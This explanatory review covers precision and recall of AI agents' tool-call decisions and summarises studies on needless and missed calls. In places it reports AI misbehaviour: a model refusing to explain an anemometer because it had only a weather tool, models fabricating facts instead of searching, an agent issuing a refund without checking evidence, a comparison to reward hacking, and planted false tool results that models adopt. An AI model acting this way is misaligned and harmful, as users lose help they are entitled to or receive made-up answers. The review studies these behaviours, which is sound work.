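# Needless and missed tool calls: precision and recall in AI agents that decide when to use tools

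## What the two errors are and how each is counted

An AI agent is a language model that can operate outside software, such as a search engine, a calculator or a booking system. Developers call each piece of software a tool. A tool call is a structured request by the model for the software to run something and return the result. For each user request, the agent either makes a call or replies without one, and either choice can be wrong. If a user asks for the French for "good morning" and the agent runs a web search before replying "bonjour", the call is needless because the request didn't warrant one. If the user asks about the weather in Paris and the agent has a weather service but replies from memory that it is mild and about 18 degrees, that counts as a missed call, even if the temperature happens to be right.

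Needless calls lower an agent's precision, which is the share of its calls that were warranted. Missed calls lower its recall, which is the share of requests warranting a call for which the agent makes one. Researchers disagree about which error does more harm and whether a single score can measure how well an agent decides. They disagree partly because of how the errors are counted, since two teams can test the same model on different mixes of requests and report very different numbers.

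### How a model makes a call

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". To give it a tool, a developer sends the tool's name, purpose and arguments along with the user's request. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The application offers the model a function named get_weather, which takes a location, and the model responds with a request to call it with "Paris" as the location. The developer's code runs the function and gets back 25 degrees. The application passes that result to the model in a second request, and the model writes the answer that the user reads. This loop can repeat for as many calls as the task takes.

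By default, the model decides whether to call a tool. OpenAI also lets developers force at least one call on every request or forbid calls. Forcing calls prevents missed calls and forbidding them prevents needless ones, so an agent can score perfectly on either error alone without judging whether a tool is needed.

A tool call counts in scoring only if software can parse it as a valid call, so a model that attempts a call but garbles the syntax is recorded as having missed it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this rule in *ASA*, a method for steering models towards or away from calls. The rule can distort comparisons between models. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, ran 22 models on 1,000 tasks in fields such as finance and medicine, and two of them wrote tool-style answers without producing clean calls that the software could execute. Soni left those two out of the main ranking, where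 their recall would have reflected formatting as much as judgement.

### The decision to call and the decisions after it

Once an agent has decided to call a tool, it still has to pick the right one, call tools in a workable order and fill in the arguments. Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris, meaning the one in France. An agent that looks up Paris, Texas, has used a bad argument, and one that opens the calendar has picked the wrong tool. Both were right to call a tool, so neither mistake is a needless or missed call in the strict sense, even though the user doesn't get the weather they asked for.

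Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026) sorted failures along these lines in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*. They ran three open-weight models (Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-E4B-it) on ToolSandbox, a test in which an agent with 34 tools handles a simulated user's requests about reminders, messages and phone settings. Of 138 failed scenarios, 81 were errors in deciding whether to call a tool: 59 missed calls and 22 needless ones. Wrong arguments accounted for 44, bad ordering for 7 and the wrong tool for 6.

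Those proportions need some discounting. In these runs, the researchers had the correct next tool suggested to the agent at every turn, which nearly eliminated wrong-tool errors. They also filed any failure that fitted several categories under the earliest decision, which is whether to call a tool. The 81 is therefore not a safe estimate of how often these errors occur naturally, but the difference between models still holds. On the same test, gpt-oss-20b missed 35 calls and made 3 needless ones, while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B missed 10 and made 14 needless ones.

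Some published measures combine the decision to call a tool with decisions about how to use it. *ARCHER* (2026), a paper on small language models that reason with a calculator, defines "tool precision" and "tool recall" so that a call earns credit only if it matches a required call in its quantities, operation and position in the sequence. If a problem requires one multiplication and the model multiplies the wrong pair of numbers, it scores zero on both measures, even though it was right to use the calculator. These measures are a sensible test of the reasoning as a whole, but they cannot isolate the decision to call.

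### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Set the later decisions aside, and every request ends in one of four ways.

| | Agent calls a tool | Agent does not call |
|---|---|---|
| **Request warrants a call** | Warranted call (true positive, TP) | Missed call (false negative, FN) |
| **Request warrants no call** | Needless call (false positive, FP) | Correct no-call (true negative, TN) |

People can disagree about whether a request belongs in the upper or lower row. Anthropic lists sending an email and looking up current prices as tasks that suit a tool, and translation and general-knowledge questions as tasks that do not, but many requests fall in between. Once someone has assigned each request to a row, the usual rates are all ratios of the four counts.

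| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) |
| No-call accuracy | TN / (TN + FP) |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) |
| Call rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) |
| Base rate of need | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) |

Precision, recall and F1 come from information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents. In a document search, precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. For example, a precision of 90% and a recall of 10% give an F1 of 18%, while their ordinary average is 50%.

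Precision, recall and F1 come from information retrieval. They ignore true negatives because a search engine gets no credit for the millions of irrelevant documents it leaves out. But correctly making no tool call is a large part of an agent's job. No-call accuracy measures this as the share of requests warranting no call on which the agent made none. Statisticians call this specificity. Its complement is the false positive rate, the share of those requests on which the agent made a call anyway.

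An invented example shows how one rate can be high while the other is low. An office assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 200 need a tool. One version of the assistant calls a tool at the slightest sign that it is needed, and another calls only when the need is clear.

| | Eager system | Reluctant system |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted calls (TP) | 190 | 120 |
| Missed calls (FN) | 10 | 80 |
| Needless calls (FP) | 240 | 16 |
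| Correct no-calls (TN) | 560 | 784 |
| Call rate | 430/1,000 = 43.0% | 136/1,000 = 13.6% |
| Precision | 190/430 = 44.2% | 120/136 = 88.2% |
| Recall | 190/200 = 95.0% | 120/200 = 60.0% |
| No-call accuracy | 560/800 = 70.0% | 784/800 = 98.0% |
| Accuracy | 750/1,000 = 75.0% | 904/1,000 = 90.4% |
| F1 | 380/630 = 60.3% | 240/336 = 71.4% |

More than half of the eager system's calls are needless, but it fails to call a tool for only 10 of the 200 people who needed one. The reluctant system fails to do so for 80, yet it scores higher on both accuracy and F1, because neither metric accounts for how much harm a missed call does. Real systems may not lean so clearly toward one error. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 misjudged when tools were needed, making needless calls and missing necessary ones.

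An evaluator can estimate precision from a record of an agent's calls by judging each one, but estimating recall also requires reviewing the requests where the agent made no call. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how training affects tool use, had GPT-6.1-Sol judge whether the first call in each sampled run was justified. The sample included only runs in which the agent attempted a call, so the paper warns that its rates don't count missed calls.

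Tool-call errors have to be counted from the record of a model's calls, not just its final answers, because a model may call a tool needlessly and still answer correctly. If a model searches the web before answering "bonjour", someone who grades only the answer will miss the search. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) therefore reports both how often a model called the tool and how often it answered correctly. It uses 500 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question needs the available tool and the other lies outside what the tool does.

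### Why precision depends on the mix of requests

Recall uses only the upper row of the four-cell table and no-call accuracy uses only the lower row. Adding more requests of the kind that need no tool leaves recall untouched, and it leaves no-call accuracy untouched too, provided the new requests are about as hard as the old ones. Precision takes one cell from each row, so it moves whenever the balance between the rows moves. Write *r* for recall, *s* for no-call accuracy and *b* for the base rate of need. Then:

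precision = *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*))

The term *rb* is the share of all requests that end in a warranted call, and the other term in the denominator is the share that end in a needless call.

An agent's precision depends on how many requests need a tool, as well as on how the agent behaves. Suppose an agent with a recall of 95% and a no-call accuracy of 90% receives 10,000 requests. If half of them need a tool, it makes 4,750 warranted calls and 500 needless ones, and its precision is about 90%. If only one in twenty needs a tool, the same agent makes 475 warranted calls and 950 needless ones, and its precision is 33%, because it has far fewer chances to make warranted calls and far more to make needless ones.

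Test designers choose their own base rates, which vary widely. Soni used 750 tasks that required a tool and 250 that did not, a base rate of 75%. *When Tools Get in the Way* uses a paired design, which fixes the base rate at 50%. Probably fewer than three quarters of the questions put to a general assistant need a tool, so an agent's precision on a test like Soni's will usually be higher than its precision in ordinary use.

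In Soni's results, Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024, missed 24% of the calls it should have made and called needlessly on 78% of the tasks that needed no tool. Those rates put its precision at about 75%, the same as an agent that called a tool on every task, because the model called about as often when it had no reason to as when it did. If only one request in five needed a tool, the same two rates would give a precision of about 20%. Qwen2.5-72B, a model of nearly the same size and age, missed 19% of the calls it should have made and made no needless ones, so its precision would be 100% on any mix of tasks. Among the newer models in the test, Grok-4.3 missed 12% and called needlessly on under 1% of the tasks that needed no tool.

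*A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human–Robot Conversation* (Lee, Gillet and colleagues, 2026) measures both errors in a home robot. Human annotators watched videos of the robot and marked what it should do at each turn of the conversation. The paper compares their marks with the calls that the robot's language model made. With OpenAI's Realtime model, requests for a camera image had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.60. The model made no needless image requests, but it missed 40% of the turns that needed one. Turning to face the person had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 1.00, partly because the designers had made it the default whenever the model called nothing else.

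For the camera, the recall of 0.60 is much more informative than the perfect precision. Lee and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0.64 for that tool. Since there were no needless calls, every error must be a missed one, and if the figures pool all the turns, the camera was needed on about nine turns in ten. A robot that requested an image on every turn would then have had a precision of about 0.90. However, the recall depends on labels about which the annotators agreed only moderately.

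### One name, different denominators

Precision can also be confused with no-call accuracy, because both fall when an agent makes needless calls. Precision divides by the number of calls the agent made, while no-call accuracy divides by the number of requests that warranted no call. In the invented example, the eager system has a no-call accuracy of 70% and a precision of 44%, so mistaking one for the other produces an error of 26 percentage points.

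No-call accuracy also goes by several names. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use, has an "irrelevance" category in which none of the available tools suits the question, so the model should call nothing. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average of 80.2% on irrelevance detection for top-tier models, and error rates of up to 37.5% for open-source ones. The first figure is no-call accuracy and the second is its complement. Precision would be useless on such a test because no request warrants a call, and any call at all makes precision zero.

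*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives the raw counts for the same category. A model fine-tuned on the researchers' own data made needless calls on 17 of 240 questions, for a no-call accuracy of 93%. Asked about traffic laws in Texas, for example, it called a tool for searching lawsuits. To work out what share of the model's calls would be needless in actual use, a developer also needs its recall and the base rate.

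Wang and colleagues instead report the false positive rate. Their method cut it from 0.15 to 0.05 on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is the same as raising no-call accuracy from 85% to 95%.

### What an agent can do instead of calling

The right-hand column of the four-cell table, "no call", combines three behaviours. An agent can answer directly, ask the user for missing details, or say that it cannot meet the request. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) introduces a test that distinguishes between them.

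In one of their examples, an agent has access only to a database of student records. A user asks for a student's grades, which the database does not hold. Calling the records tool would be needless, and answering directly would mean making up the grades, so the agent should say that it cannot help. In terms of the table's rows, the question warrants no call even though it cannot be answered without outside data, because none of the available tools can supply that data.

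A tool call can count as needless if the agent makes it before asking for a missing detail. In one run that Hwang and colleagues describe, a user asked for a reminder at 5 p.m. the next day without saying what it was for, and the agent created one with the text "Reminder". The researchers classed this call as needless because the agent should first have asked what the reminder should say. The same tool call would have been warranted after the user answered.

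Ross and colleagues point out that BFCL's irrelevance category and ToolSandbox check only whether the agent made a call, not what it did instead. An agent that invents a set of grades is therefore counted as correctly making no call. Of the 3,652 questions in their own test, 1,295 require a tool call, 1,062 require a follow-up question and 1,295 require the agent to admit that it cannot answer. A direct answer is never right, because the researchers kept only questions that a model could not answer from its training. The test therefore does not measure needless calls of the "bonjour" kind.

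The 2024 models that Ross and colleagues tested failed in different ways. The Llama models tended to call a tool whatever the situation. Llama 3.1 8B preferred a tool call on 67% of the questions for which it was offered no tools. The Qwen 2.5 and xLAM models often correctly refrained from calling, but then chose the wrong alternative. They answered directly or asked for more information, and almost never replied that they could not answer. A plain count of calls would have scored those replies as correct.

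The count of missed calls also combines different behaviors. Asked about the weather in Paris, an agent might invent a temperature, ask which Paris the user means, or claim to have no access to weather data. Each counts as one missed call, even though the follow-up question only delays the user by a few seconds, while a user given an invented temperature has no way of knowing that anything went wrong.

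## The case for calling tools sparingly

Some researchers regard needless calls as the main fault in tool-using agents and hold that an agent should call a tool only when it cannot complete the task alone. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for this view in *Position*. Their main objection is that reliance on tools keeps a model's own reasoning from improving, so they consider a needless call a mistake even when it costs nothing and the answer is right.

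### The argument from necessity

Wang, Qian and colleagues treat reasoning and tool use as two ways of reducing the same uncertainty, neither of which should be the default. Reasoning works on what the model already has in its trained parameters or in the text of the conversation, while a tool call brings in new information or changes something outside the model.

They then divide tasks by whether a particular model can complete them reliably without tools. This dividing line, the model's "knowledge boundary", differs from model to model. Their example is the question of whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. An agent that already has both facts gives the same answer with or without a search. A smaller model that never learned about Thomas would have good reason to search.

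No agent can observe its own boundary directly, so it has to estimate the probability *p* that the model will complete the task without any tool. It compares *p* with α, a confidence level that varies with the developer's tolerance for risk. If *p* is at least α, the agent keeps reasoning; otherwise, it calls a tool. With α at 0.9, a model with an estimated 95% chance of success answers without a tool. The estimate can change at every step, since each tool result gives the model more information.

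The next step concerns effort. Wang, Qian and colleagues use "epistemic effort" for the informational work that a task demands of a given model, and they split it into an internal part and an external part:

*E* = *E*(internal) + *E*(external) ≥ *E*\*

Here *E*\* is the least total effort with which any strategy succeeds. On this account, a tool call moves work outside the model without removing it. But the minimum holds by definition, and the paper gives no unit for adding a stretch of reasoning to a database query. A minimum total also does not show that external effort is worse than internal effort.

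The argument rests on a claim about learning. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, and a tool reliably supplies one, training strengthens the habit of calling the tool and the model gets no practice at the reasoning it skipped. Wang, Qian and colleagues call the result capability stagnation and compare it to reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

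They offer no experiment to support the claim, and it applies only to models that are still learning. A model with fixed parameters loses no skill by looking up Verdi. The appendix of *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* provides a little evidence. It reports how many of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, each model could solve at least half the time without tools. Qwen2.5-7B managed nine. ReTool-7B, the same model after training to use a Python interpreter, managed one. The 32-billion-parameter version managed eleven before that training and ten after. The small model seems to have stagnated or got worse, and the large one does not, but 60 problems are too few to settle it.

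The criterion also counts missed calls as errors. Wang, Qian and colleagues attribute hallucination, or fluent but false answers, to models' overconfidence in reasoning without tools. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), which introduces a test for both needless and missed calls, notes that recent studies mainly address needless ones.

### How often models call without need

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) gave early evidence of overuse in *SMART*. They found that language models called tools for problems they could solve without them. Agent systems built on language models did the same and ran about ten times slower. The paper also notes some cases where models failed to call a tool they needed. Three of the researchers also wrote the position paper, so the two works are not independent.

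Their remedy was a training set, SMART-ER, that covers mathematics, for which the tool runs code; facts that change over time, for which it searches the web; and requests where the user's intention is unclear, for which it asks the user a question. Each solution alternates between steps that the model should handle from its own knowledge and steps that need a tool, and each step includes a written reason for the choice. To work out how many years the current mayor of Paris has held office, for example, the model would need to search for who the mayor is now, but it could subtract one year from another without a tool.

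Models trained on these solutions made 24% fewer tool calls and performed more than 37% better. One with 7 billion parameters matched both a 70-billion-parameter model and OpenAI's GPT-4o. On two tests outside the training domains, the trained models kept their accuracy with a fifth of the calls. Making fewer calls may not explain all of the improvement, because the same examples also taught the models how to break a problem into steps. Another problem is that the labels are the same for every model, even though each model has a different knowledge boundary. Wang, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training may lose precision in specialised fields.

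*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* measures overuse against what each model can do alone. Its main test uses 1,319 primary-school word problems from GSM8K. Each of 16 models first attempted every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as easy for a model that got it right at least half the time, and hard otherwise. The models then attempted the problems again with an optional Python interpreter.

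| Group of models | Easy: correct alone | Easy: correct with tool | Easy: calls per problem | Hard: correct alone | Hard: correct with tool | Hard: calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and four others) | 93.2% | 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% | 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Trained by reinforcement to use tools (four) | 93.2% | 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3% | 29.1% | 1.57 |
| General open-weight (six Qwen and Llama models) | 95.8% | 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1% | 15.6% | 0.93 |

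The paper's main figure is 0.93 needless calls per easy problem, which is roughly the average of the three groups. Counting each model equally gives 0.87. Individual models ranged from 0.09 calls for GLM-4.6 to 3.09 for ReTool-32B. Every group called tools almost as often on easy problems, which it could already solve, as on hard ones, which it could not, so difficulty did not prompt the calls.

Scores on easy problems fell in all three groups once the tool was available. Gemini 3 dropped from 98.0% to 86.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B from 88.6% to 39.4%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly, and SimpleTIR-7B gained 7 points. The paper attributes the drops to needless calls, which fill the model's context with material it doesn't need.

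That explanation can't be complete. GLM-4.6 lost 5 points on easy problems while making only 9 calls per 100 problems, so more than half of those calls would have had to ruin a correct answer. Offering a model a tool can lower its accuracy even when it doesn't call the tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, six models answered 98.2% of questions correctly with no tool and 63.5% when offered a related but useless one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. When offered a weather service, it refused to explain what an anemometer is, replying that it could only provide weather information. The way *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* sorts problems probably also exaggerates the drops in accuracy a little, since some problems count as easy only because a model got lucky on them in the first test, and it may not get lucky again in the second.

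### Calls that check an answer

One objection to counting a call as needless whenever the model could have answered alone is that the call may have been a check. Agent systems in *SMART* sometimes justified their calls as a way to ensure accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time still makes errors, which a calculator might catch. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) defends such calls more generally, arguing that an agent should judge whether its evidence is good enough before committing itself and, if it isn't, gather more or probe what it has. The paper compares this to turning a Rubik's Cube to look at a hidden face, which doesn't solve any of the puzzle but makes the next move easier to choose.

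The reply is sound in principle, but agents may not gain from their checks in practice. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, using two agents that write code to crop, enlarge or measure images. For the questions on which each agent called its tool, they compared its answer with the one it gave when it had no tools.

| Outcome on questions where the agent called its tool | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
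|---|---|---|
| Right both with and without the tool | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both with and without the tool | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Wrong without the tool, right with it | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right without the tool, wrong with it | 9.4% | 4.0% |

The tool fixed about as many answers as it spoiled. When asked what a glove was made of, one agent wrote code that only reloaded the original picture. Thyme did much better on mathematical and logical reasoning, where it fixed 22.0% of answers and spoiled 3.3%, though it made few calls for that kind of reasoning. Both agents are small open models, and the balance may be different in stronger ones.

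Agents also make checks that cannot give them new information. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door, a current list of which keys worked, and an optional inspection tool, and told it in the instructions that the tool could only repeat the list. In 14 of 48 sessions, the model inspected a key before opening the door with it. When a two-line exchange about penguins came before the request, the model inspected no keys in 48 sessions. The door opened every time in both conditions, with the same key in each matched pair. The 14 inspections look like habit, since an irrelevant exchange was enough to eliminate them. Yin does not estimate the value of a check that could reveal a missing fact or correct an out-of-date one, which is the kind the reply is about.

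### Why models overuse tools

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that models told to use tools "only if necessary" behaved almost exactly as they did by default. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* attributes tool overuse to two causes and tests a remedy for each.

The first is poor self-assessment. The researchers had models answer each problem 1,024 times without tools to get a fine-grained measure of how well each model could do alone, then looked at how often it called the interpreter. A model's ability to solve a problem alone had no consistent effect on how often it made calls. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time unaided. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they almost never got right, so the same misjudgement produced missed calls as well as needless ones.

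To correct it, the researchers collected pairs of solutions to the same problem, one with few tool calls and one with many, and trained the models to prefer the one with few. Calls fell by 23% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for ReTool-32B, and accuracy rose by about 1% and 3%, respectively.

The second cause, described by Wang, Qian and colleagues, is training with rewards that depend only on the final answer. In the paper's formal model, a call is worth making if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the reward's penalty for the call. Without a penalty, even a gain of one in ten thousand justifies a call, so the training encourages overuse. During such training, Qwen2.5-7B's calls on AIME problems rose from 2.2 rounds per problem to 6.8.

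Some of the extra calls presumably helped, since the fully trained model scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME problems, against 10.4% for the model before any tool training. A better test of waste is to continue training with a small penalty for each call. The researchers deducted 0.05 from the reward for every call in a correct solution. Averaged over GSM8K and two years of the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and its accuracy fell by about one point. The 32-billion-parameter model made 61% fewer calls and gained about one point.

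The averages for the smaller model combine two different results. On GSM8K, where the problems are easier, calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 and accuracy stayed at 92%. On the harder 2024 AIME, calls halved and accuracy dropped from 40.0% to 35.8%, a little over one problem in thirty, so making fewer calls may have lowered accuracy there. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the problem for this reason, and reports fewer redundant calls, especially on easier questions, with no loss of accuracy.

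Supporters of restraint can also point to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), in which the strongest models reasoned at length and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded. Weaker models called often after little reasoning. But stronger models need tools less to begin with, so this doesn't show that calling less made any model better. And *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tested capable models for needless calls only with a Python interpreter on mathematics. Its results may not apply to looking up current information, because a model can often do arithmetic without a tool but cannot work out today's share prices.

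### How a needless call does harm

The most obvious harm of needless tool calls is wasted resources. Every call adds a step, the model has to process the result, and the tool's provider may charge a fee. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined a 9-billion-parameter agent on GAIA, a test of multi-step research questions, and had another model judge each call. The judge labelled 61% of the calls removable. That figure includes calls that the agent could have merged with a neighbouring one, so it overstates the share that served no purpose. The extra processing is also sometimes small. In the study by Guo and colleagues, DeepEyesV2 generated only 8% more text with its tools than without them. Whether the waste matters depends on how much harm a missed call would have done instead.

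A call can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in the results tools returned to 14 models. On questions they had answered correctly without a tool, the models adopted the planted error 56.4% of the time when it came from a web search and 33.5% of the time when it came from a program that ran their code. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II, a monkey, after reading doctored search results. In a smaller version of the search test, four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, gave up between 33% and 40% of their correct answers.

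This is the best evidence that a needless search can do harm as well as waste time. It also weakens the case for checking, since a check is of little use to an agent that accepts whatever the search returns. But the experiment measures what happens when a result is wrong and doesn't measure how often that occurs. If one search in a hundred returned an error of this kind, an agent that adopted 56.4% of those errors would lose about 0.6% of the answers it already had right.

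The most serious harm comes from calls that change something. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) separates calls that gather information from "consequential actions", such as issuing a refund. Suppose a customer's account shows two charges, and the agent should refund the second only if it is a duplicate, is still eligible and has the right amount. An agent that looks up the first charge, finds a matching amount and refunds the second has acted without the evidence it needed, even if the refund goes through and turns out to be correct.

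The rule that an agent should call a tool only when it cannot manage alone gives the customer little protection here. An agent cannot issue a refund by reasoning alone, so once it has taken refunding as its task, the call is necessary under the rule. The lookup that should come before the refund protects the customer, but an agent trained to make fewer lookups may skip it.

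## The case that missed calls are the worse error

The case for calling tools readily is that a missed call can leave the user with a false answer and no sign that anything is wrong, whereas a needless call usually wastes a little time and money. An agent makes the first kind of error when, for example, it skips the lookup before a refund. Researchers seldom argue as a general rule that missed calls are worse, so this section relies on experimental evidence. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) comes closest to arguing it. It proposes an "always-search policy" for small language models, so that they answer from what they have looked up instead of guessing.

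### Why a missed call is hard to notice

A developer who suspects that an agent calls tools too often can review its calls in the log. A missed call leaves only an ordinary reply, so the developer would have to check the facts in replies that look fine to find it. Users would find a missed call even harder to spot, because people mostly ask about things they don't already know.

*Search, Do not Guess* gives an example from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The model wrote that it needed to search for the director of the film *The Great Silence*, but it didn't search and then wrote that it remembered the director as Sergio Leone. The director was Sergio Corbucci. Someone who saw only the answer would have had little reason to doubt it, because Leone was a famous director of westerns. The paper also examines 66 questions that a larger model answered correctly and a trained 1.7-billion-parameter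 model got wrong. In 16 of them, the small model both searched too little and made something up.

This difference in visibility holds mainly for calls that gather information. A needless email, by contrast, can't be unsent. Errors that a search introduces are also no easier to see than errors from a missed search. When the models that Yang and colleagues tested gave up a correct answer for a false one planted in the search results, the user would also have received a fluent false reply. A search does at least give the agent a source to cite, which the user can check.

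### What models do when they don't search

A missed call does more harm when the model answers wrongly than when it admits it doesn't know. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) measures how often models answer wrongly, using 200 questions that Qwen2.5 models had failed in all five attempts without tools. The 7-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers to 62% of the questions without tools and 41% when it could choose whether to search. The rate was 24% for a version trained by reinforcement learning to use search, and 9% for one trained with the paper's own method, CARL. The 3-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, with its rate falling from 68% without tools to 14% with CARL.

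CARL and the ordinary training used the same base model, data and tools, but assigned credit differently. The ordinary method rewards or penalises a whole run at once, whereas CARL assigns credit to separate segments, so the decision to search can earn credit of its own. The paper calls the wrong answers "confident", but it counts any wrong answer, however sure it sounded. Some of them may also have followed a search that went badly. Since the model could answer none of the 200 questions alone, the test cannot show the harm of searching too much.

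*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on both errors across the same set of questions. The researchers gave four small models the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Each model first answered every question ten times without tools. If any of the ten answers was wrong, they counted a search as necessary for that model. They then offered a search tool and recorded whether the model used it.

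| Model | Searches needed | Needed searches missed | Searches not needed | Needless searches made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 215 | 146 (68%) | 602 | 108 (18%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 153 (60%) | 561 | 189 (34%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 228 | 130 (57%) | 589 | 122 (21%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 222 | 164 (74%) | 595 | 104 (17%) |

All four models missed more than half of the searches they needed, but made needless searches on at most about a third of the questions they could answer reliably. Most of the questions needed no search, so the raw counts of the two errors are closer, and Qwen3-4B's needless searches outnumbered its missed ones.

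However, the definition of a needed search is strict. A model that gets a question right nine times out of ten still counts as needing to search, even though it will probably be right without searching. Qwen3-8B's 146 missed searches therefore led to fewer than 146 wrong answers.

Reasoning before answering may prevent some of these guesses. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system in which one model directs others that search the web or write code. Without a reasoning step, the directing model often settled for a plausible guess from memory and didn't check it. It planned a series of searches instead of relying on memory when a reasoning step was added.

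### Seven models under four policies

If missed calls do more harm than needless ones, a model forced to search every time should do better than one that chooses when to search. Wu and colleagues compared the two in *To Call or Not to Call*. They took 500 names of people, places, products and other things from real ChatGPT conversations and asked seven models to write a paragraph on what they knew about each. Some names were common and others obscure, such as CDA01, an electricity-metering device. Only 262 had a Wikipedia page.

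GPT-4o split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them against the web. The paragraph's score was the share of its claims that GPT-4o judged correct. Each model answered once with no search tool and once with a required search, which returned up to five Google results. In a third run, the model decided whether to search. The researchers then constructed a fourth policy in hindsight by taking the better-scoring of the first two answers for each name.

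| Model | Never search: score | Always search: score | Own choice: score (share searched) | Best in hindsight: score (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
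| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

For all seven models, always searching scored at least as well as letting the model choose. Mistral lost the most by choosing for itself. It never searched and scored 0.70, against 0.83 when made to search. GPT-OSS searched for 30% of the names, although searching gave the better answer for 61% of them. Even if every search it made was useful, it missed at least half of the useful searches. It also did worse by its own choice with three search services other than Google: it scored 0.72 or 0.73, against 0.75 to 0.78 when it always searched.

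The argument for compulsory searches rests mostly on two of the seven models, Mistral and GPT-OSS. Three others scored the same under both policies because they chose to search at least 92% of the time anyway. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-5.5 gained only one point from always searching. GPT-5.5, by far the strongest of the seven without search, had to search for all 500 names instead of about 160 to gain that point.

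Some features of the test also favour searching. A refusal scored zero because it contained no claims to check, so an answer admitting no knowledge of CDA01 scored no better than one that was entirely made up. GPT-4o checked the claims on the web, which may have helped answers written from web pages. However, the request to "tell me what you know" may have discouraged searching, since taken literally it asks for an answer from memory. That could partly explain why Mistral never searched here but chose to search for 80% of the questions in another of the study's tests.

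### How much the hindsight policy proves

Supporters of restraint can point to the last column of the table. If GPT-5.5 had made the best choice about whether to search for each name, it would have scored 0.94 while searching for 39% of the names, compared with 0.86 when it searched for all of them. The other six models would also have beaten their always-search scores, with 51% to 61% of the searches. A large share of the compulsory searches therefore appears to have been useless or harmful.

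Some needless searches did cause harm. When GPT-OSS answered a question about "Sky Blue" without searching, it described the colour and every claim was correct. After a search, it wrote mainly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and its score fell to 0.58. The search also steered it towards a meaning the user may not have intended.

But the hindsight policy overstates how much a model could gain by choosing well when to search, because it picks the better of two scores that both depend partly on luck. Suppose that searching makes no difference, and that each answer is equally likely to score 0.8 or 0.9. Never searching and always searching both average 0.85. Taking the better score for each question averages 0.875, because at least one of the two is 0.9 three times out of four. The extra 0.025 comes from luck, so no rule for deciding when to search could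 capture it.

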